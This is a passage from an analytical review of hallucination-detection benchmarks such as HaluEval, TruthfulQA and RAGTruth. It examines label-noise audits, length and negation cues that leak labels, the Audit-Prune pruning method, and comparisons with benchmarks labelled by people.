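| To show that noise is below | Which rules out noise as the cause of gaps over | No errors found | One error | Two errors | Three errors |
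|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 points | 59 items | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 2% | 4 points | 149 items | 236 | 313 | 386 |
| 1% | 2 points | 299 items | 473 | 628 | 773 |

A check of 100 items, which is common in this field, therefore cannot show that noise is below 2%, even if it finds no wrong labels. HaluAgent's audit found three faults in 300 verified false answers, which shows only that the fault rate is below about 2.6%.

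Estimating the rate takes more work than bounding it. If about 5% of labels are wrong, estimating the rate to within 2 percentage points requires checking roughly 460 items, and to within 1 point, about 1,800. At four minutes per item, the pace in *Verifying the Verifiers*, two reviewers who each checked the same 299 items would spend about 40 hours in total. That is probably an overestimate, because the reviewers in that paper saw only disputed cases.

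A larger sample doesn't correct for reviewers' mistakes. If every label is right but the reviewers misjudge 5% of items, the audit will report 5% noise. The reviewers in that study at first agreed on only 52.4% of the disputed items, so they rechecked 171 of them to separate their own mistakes from real ambiguity. Reviewers also have to apply the benchmark's intended labeling rule. If they check answers for faithfulness to a short reference, they will confirm labels that are wrong about factual correctness.

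Models can reduce the work by choosing which items people review, but they miss many errors. In one check on images, Guo counted an image as mislabelled only if two model judges agreed that it was. The judges flagged 17% of the images, but 32% were actually mislabelled. About a quarter of their flags were wrong, and they found only 40% of the mislabelled images.

A builder who uses such a screen should also have people check a random sample of the items it passed. Suppose a model flags 1,500 of 10,000 items and reviewers confirm that 900 of those have wrong labels. If the reviewers also find 6 wrong labels in a random sample of 300 from the remaining 8,500, then about 170 of those 8,500 probably have wrong labels. This raises the estimated noise rate from 9% to about 10.7%.

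A single noise rate for the whole benchmark can still hide the errors that matter most. Correct and false answers need separate samples because their labels go wrong for different reasons, and any "hard" subset needs its own because errors tend to collect there. If the answers come from several models, each model needs a separate sample too. In *Verify with Caution*, the checker overstated Llama's error rate by 16 points and Mistral's by only 6, a difference that an overall noise rate would not have revealed.

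## How the wording of answers gives the label away

A benchmark with perfect labels can still fail to test what its builders intended if a detector can score well from the wording of the answers alone. This problem, cue leakage, is severe in HaluEval's question-answering items.

### The length gap in HaluEval

False answers in HaluEval average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues report these figures in *Judging by the Cover* (2026) and credit *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) with discovering the gap. But Friel and Sanyal had already reported it in October 2023, a few months after HaluEval appeared. They measured averages of 66 characters for false answers and 14 for correct ones, and found that 90% of the correct answers but only 5% of the false ones were under 25 characters. They excluded HaluEval from their own benchmark because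 they thought its false answers were unlike natural hallucinations, and gave the length gap as an example.

By their figures, a very simple detector that labels any answer of 25 characters or more as false would catch 95% of the false answers and wrongly flag 10% of the correct ones. It would be right 92.5% of the time.

The correct answers are the reference answers from HotpotQA, which are mostly names, dates and other short phrases. ChatGPT wrote only the false answers, and it tends to write sentences, so the gap in length does not show that it writes more when told to hallucinate. Friel and Sanyal mistakenly describe the correct answers as ordinary ChatGPT output. The prompt allowed about five extra words, but the average gap is almost nine, so ChatGPT must often have exceeded the limit. The Zilpo Road example in the prompt has no gap, because "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" are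 equally long. A more typical false answer would be "Drivers can reach Zilpo Road by taking U.S. Highway 70 north."

Janiak and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence of a general link between long answers and hallucination. HaluEval can't support that link, because no model wrote its correct answers. The paper's better evidence comes from natural answers by two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to questions from three datasets. The wrong answers tended to be longer, but length was only a modest clue. With five worked examples in the prompt, using length alone to detect hallucinations gave an average AUC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral.

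The same experiments show that a detector can depend on answer length without measuring it. Eigenscore, which measures how consistent a model's internal states are across several answers, correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Someone building such a detector might not notice that recognising long answers was raising its benchmark score.

### The six-feature audit

Namjoo and colleagues measured how well a program can separate correct answers from false ones using only six crude features of the text.

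| Feature | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Opening negation | Whether the answer starts with wording such as "No" or "There is no" |
| Negation count | The number of words such as "not", "never" and "nothing" |
| Hedging | The share of words such as "might" and "usually" |
| Length | The number of words |
| Word length | The average length of a word |
| Variety | The number of different words divided by the total number |

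The program is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. It learns the weights from four-fifths of the benchmark and predicts the labels of the remaining fifth, repeating this until every answer has a prediction. Both answers to a question are always in the same fifth. The program never receives the question or the source, so it can't check whether an answer is true.

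Namjoo and colleagues ran this audit on 14 existing benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (questions) | Detecting prompted hallucinations | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Detecting prompted medical hallucinations | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA (two options) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 62.2% | 0.641 |
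| FEVER | Checking claims against Wikipedia | 54.8% | 0.578 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 50.2% | 0.509 |

Wording gives the label away most in the two benchmarks with model-written false answers. In HaluEval, length explains nearly all of this, since the AUC falls from 0.973 to 0.544 without the last three features in the list.

MedHallu's clues are more varied, since word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710 and the six features together give 0.821. As in HaluEval, the correct and false answers come from different sources. The correct ones are conclusions from biomedical papers, and a Qwen model wrote the false ones, so their wording probably differs in more than length. The difficulty filter that Pandit and colleagues used does nothing to make correct and false answers look alike.

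### Clues in a human-written benchmark

Cue leakage also occurs in benchmarks written by people, such as TruthfulQA. In its original multiple-choice version, each question has one correct answer and four or five false ones, and many of the false answers are paraphrases of each other. A test-taker can rule those out without knowing the subject, because two answers with the same meaning can't both be the only correct one. Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% with the question hidden. They advised researchers to stop using both this version and HaluEval.

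Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) responded with a two-option version of the benchmark in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They picked the false answers by hand and matched them to the correct ones in format and length where they could. They also argued that past results were probably valid, because nearly all models scored higher on the new version. They reasoned that if the extra options had given useful hints, capable models would have done better on the old one. But random guessing scores 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or six, so most models would score higher on the new version even if they had exploited some hints in the old one.

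The matching worked for length, with averages of 9.4 words for correct answers and 8.6 for false ones, but not for negation. A quarter of the correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the audit's AUC falls from 0.715 to 0.592.

Namjoo and colleagues point out that a negative answer is often appropriate in TruthfulQA. The questions concern misconceptions, and the truthful answer to a question about the effects of a superstition is usually that nothing will happen. The clue therefore comes partly from the subject matter, but it still weakens the test, because a model that favoured negative answers for any reason would look more truthful than it is.

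### Which detectors can use the clues

A high AUC in the audit shows that a clue exists, but a particular detector may not have used it. ChatGPT's accuracy on HaluEval's questions was 62.59%, far below what the length rule would score, so ChatGPT was clearly not following that rule. A model given instructions but no labelled examples cannot learn that long answers in this benchmark are usually false.

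The risk is greatest for detectors that learn from the benchmark itself, including models trained on its items and, in some cases, prompts that an optimiser has tuned on them. Chen and colleagues tested a fine-tuned detector that was almost perfect on HaluEval but much less accurate on their own benchmark. Answer length could explain the gap, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

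Cue leakage matters only when the tested model sees the prepared answers, as it does in the true-or-false and multiple-choice versions of an item. The open version, such as "When was Rembrandt born?", shows no options, so their wording can't help the model.

### The flaw spreads to HaluBench

Cue leakage can spread when one benchmark copies items from another. HaluBench, from Patronus AI, has 14,900 test items covering several subjects. Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of them are copies of HaluEval's question-answering items with the original labels. On these items, the six-feature program reached an AUC of 0.971.

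If a detector uses only surface features, is right on 94% of the items copied from HaluEval and guesses on the rest, it will score about 80% on HaluBench as a whole. A researcher who uses HaluBench to confirm good results on HaluEval is mostly repeating the same test, because most HaluBench items come from HaluEval.

### Removing the passage

A detector that compares answers with a passage should do much worse when the passage is missing. Chundru and Biswas (2026) tested this on HaluEval in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 21,000 items that included the passage, then evaluated the same model with and without it.

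| Part of HaluEval | F1 with source | F1 without source |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Conversations | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |

On questions, the detector hardly needed the passage. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the false answers contain implausible names or numbers, which the detector can spot from the question and answer alone. That may be true of some items, but the length gap is a simpler explanation, since the 25-character rule would have an F1 of about 0.93 without using even the question.

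The overall fall, from 0.91 to 0.82, is weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that the detector reasons about the source instead of exploiting surface patterns. The detector had always received a source during training, so without one its input was unlike what it had been trained on, which may explain some of the loss on summaries. A fairer comparison would train a second detector without any sources and test it the same way. The result for questions doesn't have this problem, because unfamiliar input could only have lowered the score, and the score barely moved.

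The same detector failed on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where its accuracy and F1 are the same as those of a detector that flags every claim. Chundru and Biswas attribute the failure to the technical vocabulary. The detector would also fail this way if it had learned to flag full sentences, and their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

Cue leakage can also make a model seem to improve. Chundru and Biswas trained a small Qwen model to prefer HaluEval's correct answers to its false ones, then used their detector to score the model's new answers. The share flagged as hallucinated fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. They acknowledge that the training and the scoring both came from HaluEval. On questions, some of the drop could have come from the model learning to answer briefly, whether or not its answers were true. They don't report the length of its answers before and after training,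 which would be an easy way to check.

### Testing the argument of PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (*PARALLAX*, 2026) also conclude that high scores on HaluEval come from how it was built. They tested 22 detection methods, most of which use a model's internal activations, on six benchmarks. Their conclusion is right, but several steps in their argument for it are wrong.

They say that HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions put the correct and the false answer into the same prompt. To show that the text gives the label away, they use a baseline that measures how many words two answers share, with more weight on rare words:

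score = cos(word weights of the false answer, word weights of the reference answer)

The baseline reached an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu infer that a method with a similar score has detected only differences in surface text.

But the baseline compares each answer with the recorded one. "U.S. Highway 60" is identical to the recorded answer, so its similarity is 1. "U.S. Highway 70" has a lower similarity, about 0.67 when every word has the same weight. The baseline therefore separates the two perfectly, even though they have the same length and style. A detector in ordinary use has no reference answer, so this result can't show that the wording would help it. The six-feature audit avoids the problem because it examines each answer alone.

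The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Comparing each answer with the reference should give an AUC close to 1 on any benchmark where false answers use different words from correct ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report only 0.69 for TruthfulQA, so their program may have calculated something else. As printed, the formula gives one number for each pair of answers, and they don't explain how they turn that number into a score for a single answer.

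HaluEval's protocol gives the detector one answer at a time, so the claim about the prompt is wrong for HaluEval. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu built prompts that contained both answers, the leak they describe was in their prompts. HaluEval does leak the label through the difference in length between correct and hallucinated answers, even when the detector sees only one answer.

Another problem with the DRIFT paper's contrast between old and new kinds of benchmark is that two-thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. The paper treats HaluBench as a set of freely generated answers and uses it, along with the human-labelled RAGTruth, to show what detectors can do once the artifacts are gone. Its own results hint at the problem. The text baseline scores about 0.50 on freely generated benchmarks in one diagram, but 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results. Also, when the DRIFT detector was trained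 on one benchmark and tested on another, the best result by far was from HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.725. The paper attributes this to the two being of the same kind, which contradicts its own classification. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker (0.560), so shared items can't fully explain the result.

Because of the copied items, the high scores on HaluBench do not show that detectors can work without relying on artifacts. DRIFT scored 0.915 there, and SAPLMA, an older detector that also learns from labelled activations, scored 0.911. SAPLMA's result is puzzling because it scored only 0.54 on HaluEval. Suppose two-thirds of the correct answers and two-thirds of the false ones in the HaluBench sample came from HaluEval. If SAPLMA did no better on those answers than on HaluEval itself, it could not have scored above about 0.79 on HaluBench. Something else must have differed between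 the two tests, such as the prompts or the training.

One of their experiments is still useful because it doesn't depend on the text baseline or on HaluBench. When they had a model answer HaluEval's questions freely and ran DRIFT on those answers instead of the prepared ones, its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The fall has more than one possible cause, since natural errors may be harder to detect than prompted ones, but it suggests that a high score on HaluEval's prepared answers is weak evidence of how well a detector performs on real ones.

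### Audit-Prune

A builder who finds cue leakage can remove the pairs of answers that cause most of it. Namjoo and colleagues automated this in a procedure called Audit-Prune:

1. For each pair, subtract the false answer's features from the correct answer's. Divide each difference by the feature's standard deviation, so that words and negations are on the same scale.
2. Fit the six-feature program to the whole benchmark to get a weight for each feature.
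3. Give each pair a score for how much it reinforces the overall pattern.
4. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the program and measure the AUC again. Repeat until the AUC reaches a chosen target.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above the target.

The score in the third step is

b = Σ (size of the feature's weight × size of the pair's difference)

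where the sum includes only features on which the pair leans the same way as the benchmark overall. Suppose correct answers generally have more negations and more words than false ones, and the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.3 for length. In one pair, the correct answer has two standard deviations more negations but is one standard deviation shorter. Its score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Length adds nothing, because on length this pair goes against the pattern and so helps to hide it.

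With a target AUC of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and the program's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. When Namjoo and colleagues randomly swapped the labels within pairs, about 5% of the trials gave an AUC of at least 0.528, so the remaining leakage is barely detectable. Refitting after each removal was essential, because a simpler version that scored the pairs once and removed them in that order never got the AUC below 0.583.

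| Target AUC | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 598 |
| 0.55 | 492 |
| 0.53 | 476 |
| 0.51 | 401 |

The AUC of 0.528 is partly a product of the selection, since Audit-Prune chose the pairs to lower this measure. The selection also affects the comparison with AFLite, an older method that removes the items classifiers predict most easily from a numerical representation of their meaning. AFLite's version had an AUC of 0.603 with 476 pairs left, but Audit-Prune was bound to do better on a measure based on its own six features, as Namjoo and colleagues more or less admit. AFLite may have removed other clues that the audit doesn't measure, but it may also have removed good items that were easy for legitimate reasons.

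Pruning changed the models' ranking only slightly. The rankings of 14 open models on the pruned and full sets had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, but 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set, so this gap from the average could be due to chance.

Pruning changed the benchmark's coverage. Every category has at least one pair left, but only 1 of 10 remains on politics, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 6 of 22 on superstitions, while a category about confusion over location kept all 11. The right answer to a superstition question tends to be "nothing happens", so pruning removed many of the questions closest to TruthfulQA's purpose.

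### Whether pruning makes detectors better

To check whether the clues mislead trained classifiers, Namjoo and colleagues built a test set of 131 pairs with the usual pattern reversed. The true answers are short and direct, while the false ones are longer and hedged and open with a negation. One false answer about juice diets begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice", which sounds like TruthfulQA's correct answers but states the myth.

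Simple classifiers were trained on representations from nine language models, once with all of TruthfulQA and once with the pruned set. The table shows how often some of these classifiers chose the true answer in the reversed pairs.

| Model supplying the representation | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on the pruned 476 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
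| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% |

Five of the nine improved significantly, and none got significantly worse. Training on random sets of 476 pairs brought no comparable gain, so the benefit came from which pairs were removed. On a second set of 131 pairs, with no deliberate reversal, pruning made no significant difference to any of the nine.

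Llama's 26.7% is far below the 50% expected from chance, so the classifier had learned to rely on a style that led to wrong answers. After pruning it was still slightly below 50%, which suggests that the six features had not captured everything misleading in the training data.

Pruning works only when enough pairs don't follow the pattern. TruthfulQA had enough, but nearly all the false answers in HaluEval are longer, so Audit-Prune would probably have to discard most of that benchmark. Namjoo and colleagues audited HaluEval and MedHallu but did not try to repair them.

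### Preventing the clues

It is better to avoid the clues when writing the items, by matching the answers in length and style. This can mean shortening the false answer to a phrase or expanding the correct one to a sentence. A length limit in the prompt isn't enough, as HaluEval's five-word rule shows, so a program should count the words and reject pairs that differ too much in length. It should also check features other than length, because TruthfulQA matched length but left negation as a clue.

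Matching the style of true and false answers can make their labels wrong. When Namjoo and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 for false answers that opened with a negation, it sometimes negated the myth and produced a true statement, such as "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon." They rewrote the prompt to prevent this, but only 131 of 240 candidate pairs survived the checks and deduplication. Another model then flagged 40 of the 111 pairs from the new prompt because the restyled false answer might no longer make its original claim. The team kept these after checking every pair against written sources. Anyone who rewrites answers to remove clues has to verify them again, whereas pruning leaves the remaining answers and their labels unchanged.

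Small edits to a correct text are a safer way to match style. HaluCheck and the code benchmark by Kovács and colleagues change a few words, so any clue to the label can only be in those words. The edits can still leave a clue, since HaluCheck's edited English passages were slightly less predictable to a language model than the originals.

Another remedy is to have one model write both answers, which removes the mismatch between human and machine writing. The set of 131 pairs without reversed clues is a small test of this, because Claude wrote both answers to each question in a single response and was told to ignore negation, hedging and length. The six-feature program still picked the true answer in 59.5% of pairs after training on all of TruthfulQA, and in 67.9% after training on the pruned version. Chance would give 50%, so some clues remained.

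C-FAITH also uses one model to write both correct and false answers, but gives it different instructions for each. The instructions for false answers suggest citing invented data or authorities, so if correct answers seldom mention either, such citations are a clue that an answer is false.

Whatever the method, a builder can publish the scores that a trained detector gets when parts of the input are missing. Each of these tests rules out a different explanation for the scores.

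| What the detector receives | What could explain a high score |
|---|---|
| Six surface features of the answer | Differences in style |
| The answer | Style, or general knowledge about whether the statement is true |
| The question and answer | Style, or knowledge of the subject |
| The passage, question and answer | Any of these, or a real comparison with the passage |

The gap between the last two rows is the best measure of how much an item tests faithfulness, provided the builder trains a separate detector for each row. A high score in the second row is hard to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model trained on the options alone reached 83% on the newer TruthfulQA. Part of that score must come from ordinary knowledge, because nobody needs to see the question to reject the claim that swallowed seeds grow into watermelons in the stomach. The six features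 contain no such knowledge, so a high score from them is easier to interpret.

### What a surface audit cannot detect

A low AUC shows only that these six features, combined in this way, don't separate the answers. Other clues may remain in sentence structure or vocabulary. For example, if every false answer in a benchmark contained the word "renowned", the audit would miss it. Namjoo and colleagues warn that a larger set of features would find more leakage but could also make Audit-Prune overfit to chance patterns in the data.

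Logistic regression adds up its features, so it can also miss patterns where the label doesn't become steadily more or less likely as a feature increases. Suppose all the false answers have about ten words, while half the correct ones have three and the other half have seventeen. The average lengths are the same, so a logistic regression on length wouldn't detect the difference, but a slightly more flexible classifier could separate the answers perfectly.

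Some clues appear only when an answer is compared with its question or with the other options, so an audit of each answer alone can't detect them. False answers might repeat the question's wording more often than correct ones, or give a place when the question asks for a date. In TruthfulQA's original version, the clue was that several options meant the same thing.

The word lists are in English, so C-FAITH would need Chinese lists of negations and hedges, and a benchmark in several languages would need an audit for each language. Leaks are also hard to rule out in small benchmarks. On RTE, a set of 277 texts, the AUC was 0.500, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.435 to 0.571, so the audit could have missed a mild leak.

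An audit of wording also can't find wrong labels. If a generator writes a true statement in the same style as the recorded answer and the pipeline labels it false, the pair will look balanced. Audit-Prune might be more likely to keep such pairs, because an accidental paraphrase of the correct answer shares its surface features. A builder who prunes a benchmark for style should therefore have people check a sample of the remaining pairs.

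## Comparison with benchmarks labelled by people

Some benchmarks consist of natural hallucinations that people have labelled. They offer a check on automatically constructed benchmarks, because a detector that does well on generated items but badly on real mistakes may have learned features of the generated items that don't indicate hallucination. But people also make labelling errors, and the two kinds of benchmark usually differ in other ways besides the source of the false answers.

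### How people label natural hallucinations

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses from six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. The models answered everyday questions, each from three web passages, described restaurants and bars from business data and customer reviews, or summarised news articles. One passage said that 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and give the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks, but a model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks.

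Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked the hallucinated words in each response, and a third person stepped in when their marks differed considerably. They marked any statement the source didn't support, even if it was probably true, but gave the probably true ones an extra tag so that users of the benchmark can treat them differently.

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) took summaries by ten models from a public hallucination leaderboard, favouring harder cases on which five popular detectors disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the 660 summaries that remained after cleaning. They could mark a passage as a clear ("unwanted") hallucination, as "benign" (unsupported but acceptable to a reader) or as "questionable" (people might reasonably disagree).

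Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TRIVIA+, has much longer source documents, averaging 9,300 characters. Annotators gave each sentence of an answer one of four labels, and the whole answer counted as unfaithful if the source contradicted or didn't mention even one claim. In one training example, an article quotes Pete Docter about a fifth *Toy Story* film. An answer that calls him Pixar's chief creative officer is unfaithful because the article doesn't give his job title.

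The last two benchmarks are not random samples of natural errors. Chen and colleagues kept questions where one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, because such answers were more likely to be wrong. Some of FaithBench's passages were written to trick models.

### How reliable the human labels are

| Benchmark | Labels per response | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Two, sometimes a third | 91.8% on responses, 78.8% on spans |
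| FaithBench | Two or three, then discussion | Alpha of 0.58 to 0.75 after discussion |
| TRIVIA+ | Two to six for a third of the data, three for the rest | Fleiss's kappa of 0.46 |
| HaluEval, human-labelled part | Three | Fleiss's kappa of 0.811 |

RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.83, if each annotator marked 43% of responses as hallucinated (the final share). FaithBench's figures overstate how often annotators agreed independently, because they had already discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, alpha was as low as 0 in some cases.

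TRIVIA+ gives the clearest measure of human error. After two rounds of training, its 18 annotators were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% when two of them agreed. Chen and colleagues therefore started with two labels per sentence, added two more if the annotators disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. For the remaining two-thirds of the data, they dropped the weakest annotators and collected three labels per sentence.

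If the annotators' mistakes were independent, two matching labels would be right at least 92% of the time. The actual figure was 89%, which suggests that they shared some mistakes. A majority of three independent annotators, each 77% accurate, would be right about 87% of the time. The real labels may be more accurate than that because the weakest annotators were no longer taking part. But if 13% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would have an F1 of only about 0.8 on TRIVIA+, so a low score would be partly due to errors in the labels.

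HaluEval's human-labelled part has much higher agreement. Li and colleagues picked the 30 labellers who agreed most with the researchers on test examples, which probably raised agreement. The labellers also had a different task, judging ChatGPT's replies to general requests with a search engine instead of a long document. In one reply, ChatGPT suggested that the oldest cat photo might be "Cat with Blue Ribbon", supposedly taken in 1840. High agreement does not prove that such labels are right, because three people may all miss the same convincing invention.

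Combining the human-labelled datasets doesn't remove their errors. *SHAM-Bench* brings together 6,461 texts in which people marked hallucinated spans. GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked spans, and GPT-5.4 classified 64% of these misses as human labelling errors. If those classifications are correct, about 16% of all the marked spans are wrong. However, nobody checked them, and GPT-5.4 may be biased towards a model from its own family.

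### A detector that is nearly perfect on HaluEval

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the two kinds of benchmark. They fine-tuned a small Mistral model on each benchmark's training items and tested it on the same benchmark's test items. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval's questions, 0.671 on RAGTruth's and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. They conclude that prompted hallucinations are easier to detect than natural ones and that benchmarks built from them are deceptive.

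Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A detector that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of hallucinated answers, p, so its F1 is

2p / (1 + p)

Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, so a detector that flags every answer would get an F1 score of 0.67. The same detector would score 0.45 on RAGTruth's question-answering part as a whole, where 29% of answers are hallucinated. The published precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that the share in the RAGTruth test items was only about 18%, which would lower the score to 0.31.

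To correct for this, the table shows the F1 each detector would have if half the answers were hallucinated and its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same. It also includes a judge model that received only instructions, with no training on the benchmarks.

| | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share hallucinated in the test items | 50% | about 18% | 35% |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
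| Fine-tuned detector: published F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Fine-tuned detector: F1 at 50% | 0.996 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned detector: AUC | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Prompted judge: published F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Prompted judge: F1 at 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Prompted judge: AUC | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

For the fine-tuned detector, the correction removes about a third of the gap between HaluEval and RAGTruth and a quarter of the gap between HaluEval and TRIVIA+. For the judge, it removes the entire gap between HaluEval and RAGTruth. The AUC figures, which don't depend on the share of hallucinated answers, show the same pattern.

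Passage length explains little of the remaining shortfall. HaluEval's passages average 344 characters, and all the detectors did worse on TRIVIA+ when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. But even on TRIVIA+ sources of under 1,000 characters, the fine-tuned detector's F1 was only 0.725. Errors in the human labels must account for some of the shortfall. The amount of training data may also contribute, since HaluEval supplied several times as many answers as either of the other datasets.

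The remaining gap comes mainly from the detector trained on HaluEval's own items, which could learn to use the difference in length between true and false answers. The judge could not learn this, and it did no better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that HaluEval contains clues a detector can learn, but much weaker evidence that prompted errors are inherently easier to recognise.

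SelfCheckGPT, an untrained method that compares an answer with fresh answers to the same question, complicates this reading. Its AUC was about 0.91 on HaluEval, 0.58 on RAGTruth and between 0.73 and 0.80 on TRIVIA+. The format of the answers may explain these differences. RAGTruth's answers average 119 words and can differ from a fresh answer in many harmless ways, whereas most of HaluEval's correct answers are a name or a date.

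### Prompted and human errors on the same questions

A fairer test would keep the questions the same and change only who wrote the false answers. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, did this for 212 questions on subjects such as programming, medicine and finance. A non-expert first answered them from memory. For example, when asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, this person described a way of correcting how proteins fold. The wrong answers averaged 57 words and the correct ones 56. Marín then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions.

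In the detection test, a program converted the question and both answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and picked the answer closer to the question as the true one. Guessing would be right half the time. The ranges below cover four programs that make the vectors.

| Source of the false answers | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A person answering from memory | 69% to 78% |
| Claude, told to write false answers | 73% to 76% |
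| HaluEval (500 pairs, different questions) | 88% to 97% |

Marín attributes the high scores on HaluEval to traces that prompting leaves in a text. The middle row makes that unlikely as a general explanation, because Claude's answers were also prompted and were about as hard to spot as the person's. A better explanation is that HaluEval's correct answers are short and come from one source, while its false answers are longer and come from another.

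The test's accuracy also depended more on the kind of question than on who wrote the false answer. On the person's errors, the test was right 88% of the time for questions about how the world works but only 57% of the time for subjects whose answers follow a fixed template, such as technical specifications. The experiment is limited because it used one person, and someone guessing from memory may not make the mistakes a chatbot makes. The test is also weak because it measures an answer's resemblance to the question without checking the answer against a source.

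### From planted errors to real ones

A test in *HalluPeer* suggests that synthetic errors can teach a detector to find natural ones even if they imitate them poorly. Two experts checked 1,161 peer reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS conference against the papers under review and found 20 errors, so 1.7% of the reviews contained one. A detector trained on errors planted in reviews from a different conference found all 20.

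| Detector | Found (of 20) | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 16 | 264 | 6% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 | 85% | 85% |

On real errors, the best trained detector had a precision of 7%. On planted errors from the same conference, where half the reviews contained one, its precision was 87% and its recall 85%. Most of the drop in precision comes from the rarity of real errors rather than from a failure of transfer. With the same recall and false-alarm rate as on the planted errors, the detector would have found 17 of the 20 real errors and raised about 145 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 10%.

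The false-alarm rate did get worse, rising from about 13% to 22%. When the team inspected flagged reviews, it found that one cause was reviewers repeating an exaggerated claim from the paper itself, which the detector attributes to the reviewer. In a separate check of 200 flagged passages, experts confirmed only 11 as real hallucinations, which fits the low precision.

Training on planted errors helped both Qwen models find more real errors with fewer false alarms. The larger model found only one more error, so the fall in its false alarms from 337 to 252 is better evidence of improvement. Twenty errors are too few to establish perfect recall, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 83%. The trained detector could still be useful as a first filter, because it cuts the number of reviews someone has to read from 1,161 to 272. Claude, with no special training, left only 20 to read,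 though it missed three errors.

SHAM-Bench makes it possible to compare detectors trained on different kinds of labels, but one of its main results is misleading. It averages the scores of individual answers, and a detector apparently gets a perfect score on a sound answer if it flags nothing. About 82% of RAGTruth's test answers to questions are sound, so a detector that never flagged anything would score about 0.82. Two detectors trained on RAGTruth's human labels scored only slightly higher there, at 0.833 and 0.865. The PsiloQA detector scored 0.072, mainly because it was trained mostly on hallucinated answers and flags far too much.

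FaithBench and Mu-SHROOM are more informative because none of these detectors was trained on them and hallucinations are more common in both. The scores measure how well the words a detector marks match the words people marked.

| Detector | Training labels | FaithBench | Mu-SHROOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | A model's labels on unprompted errors | 0.225 | 0.556 |
| FAVA | Synthetic errors | 0.310 | 0.463 |
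| LettuceDetect | Human labels (RAGTruth) | 0.307 | 0.463 |
| RAGTruth's own detector | Human labels (RAGTruth) | 0.323 | 0.435 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | None | 0.387 | 0.642 |

FAVA did about as well as the two detectors trained on human labels. RAGTruth's detector scored 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries but only 0.323 on FaithBench's, so training on human labels doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on another dataset. GPT-5-mini, which wasn't trained as a detector, beat all four on both datasets.

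### Whether the two kinds of benchmark rank systems alike

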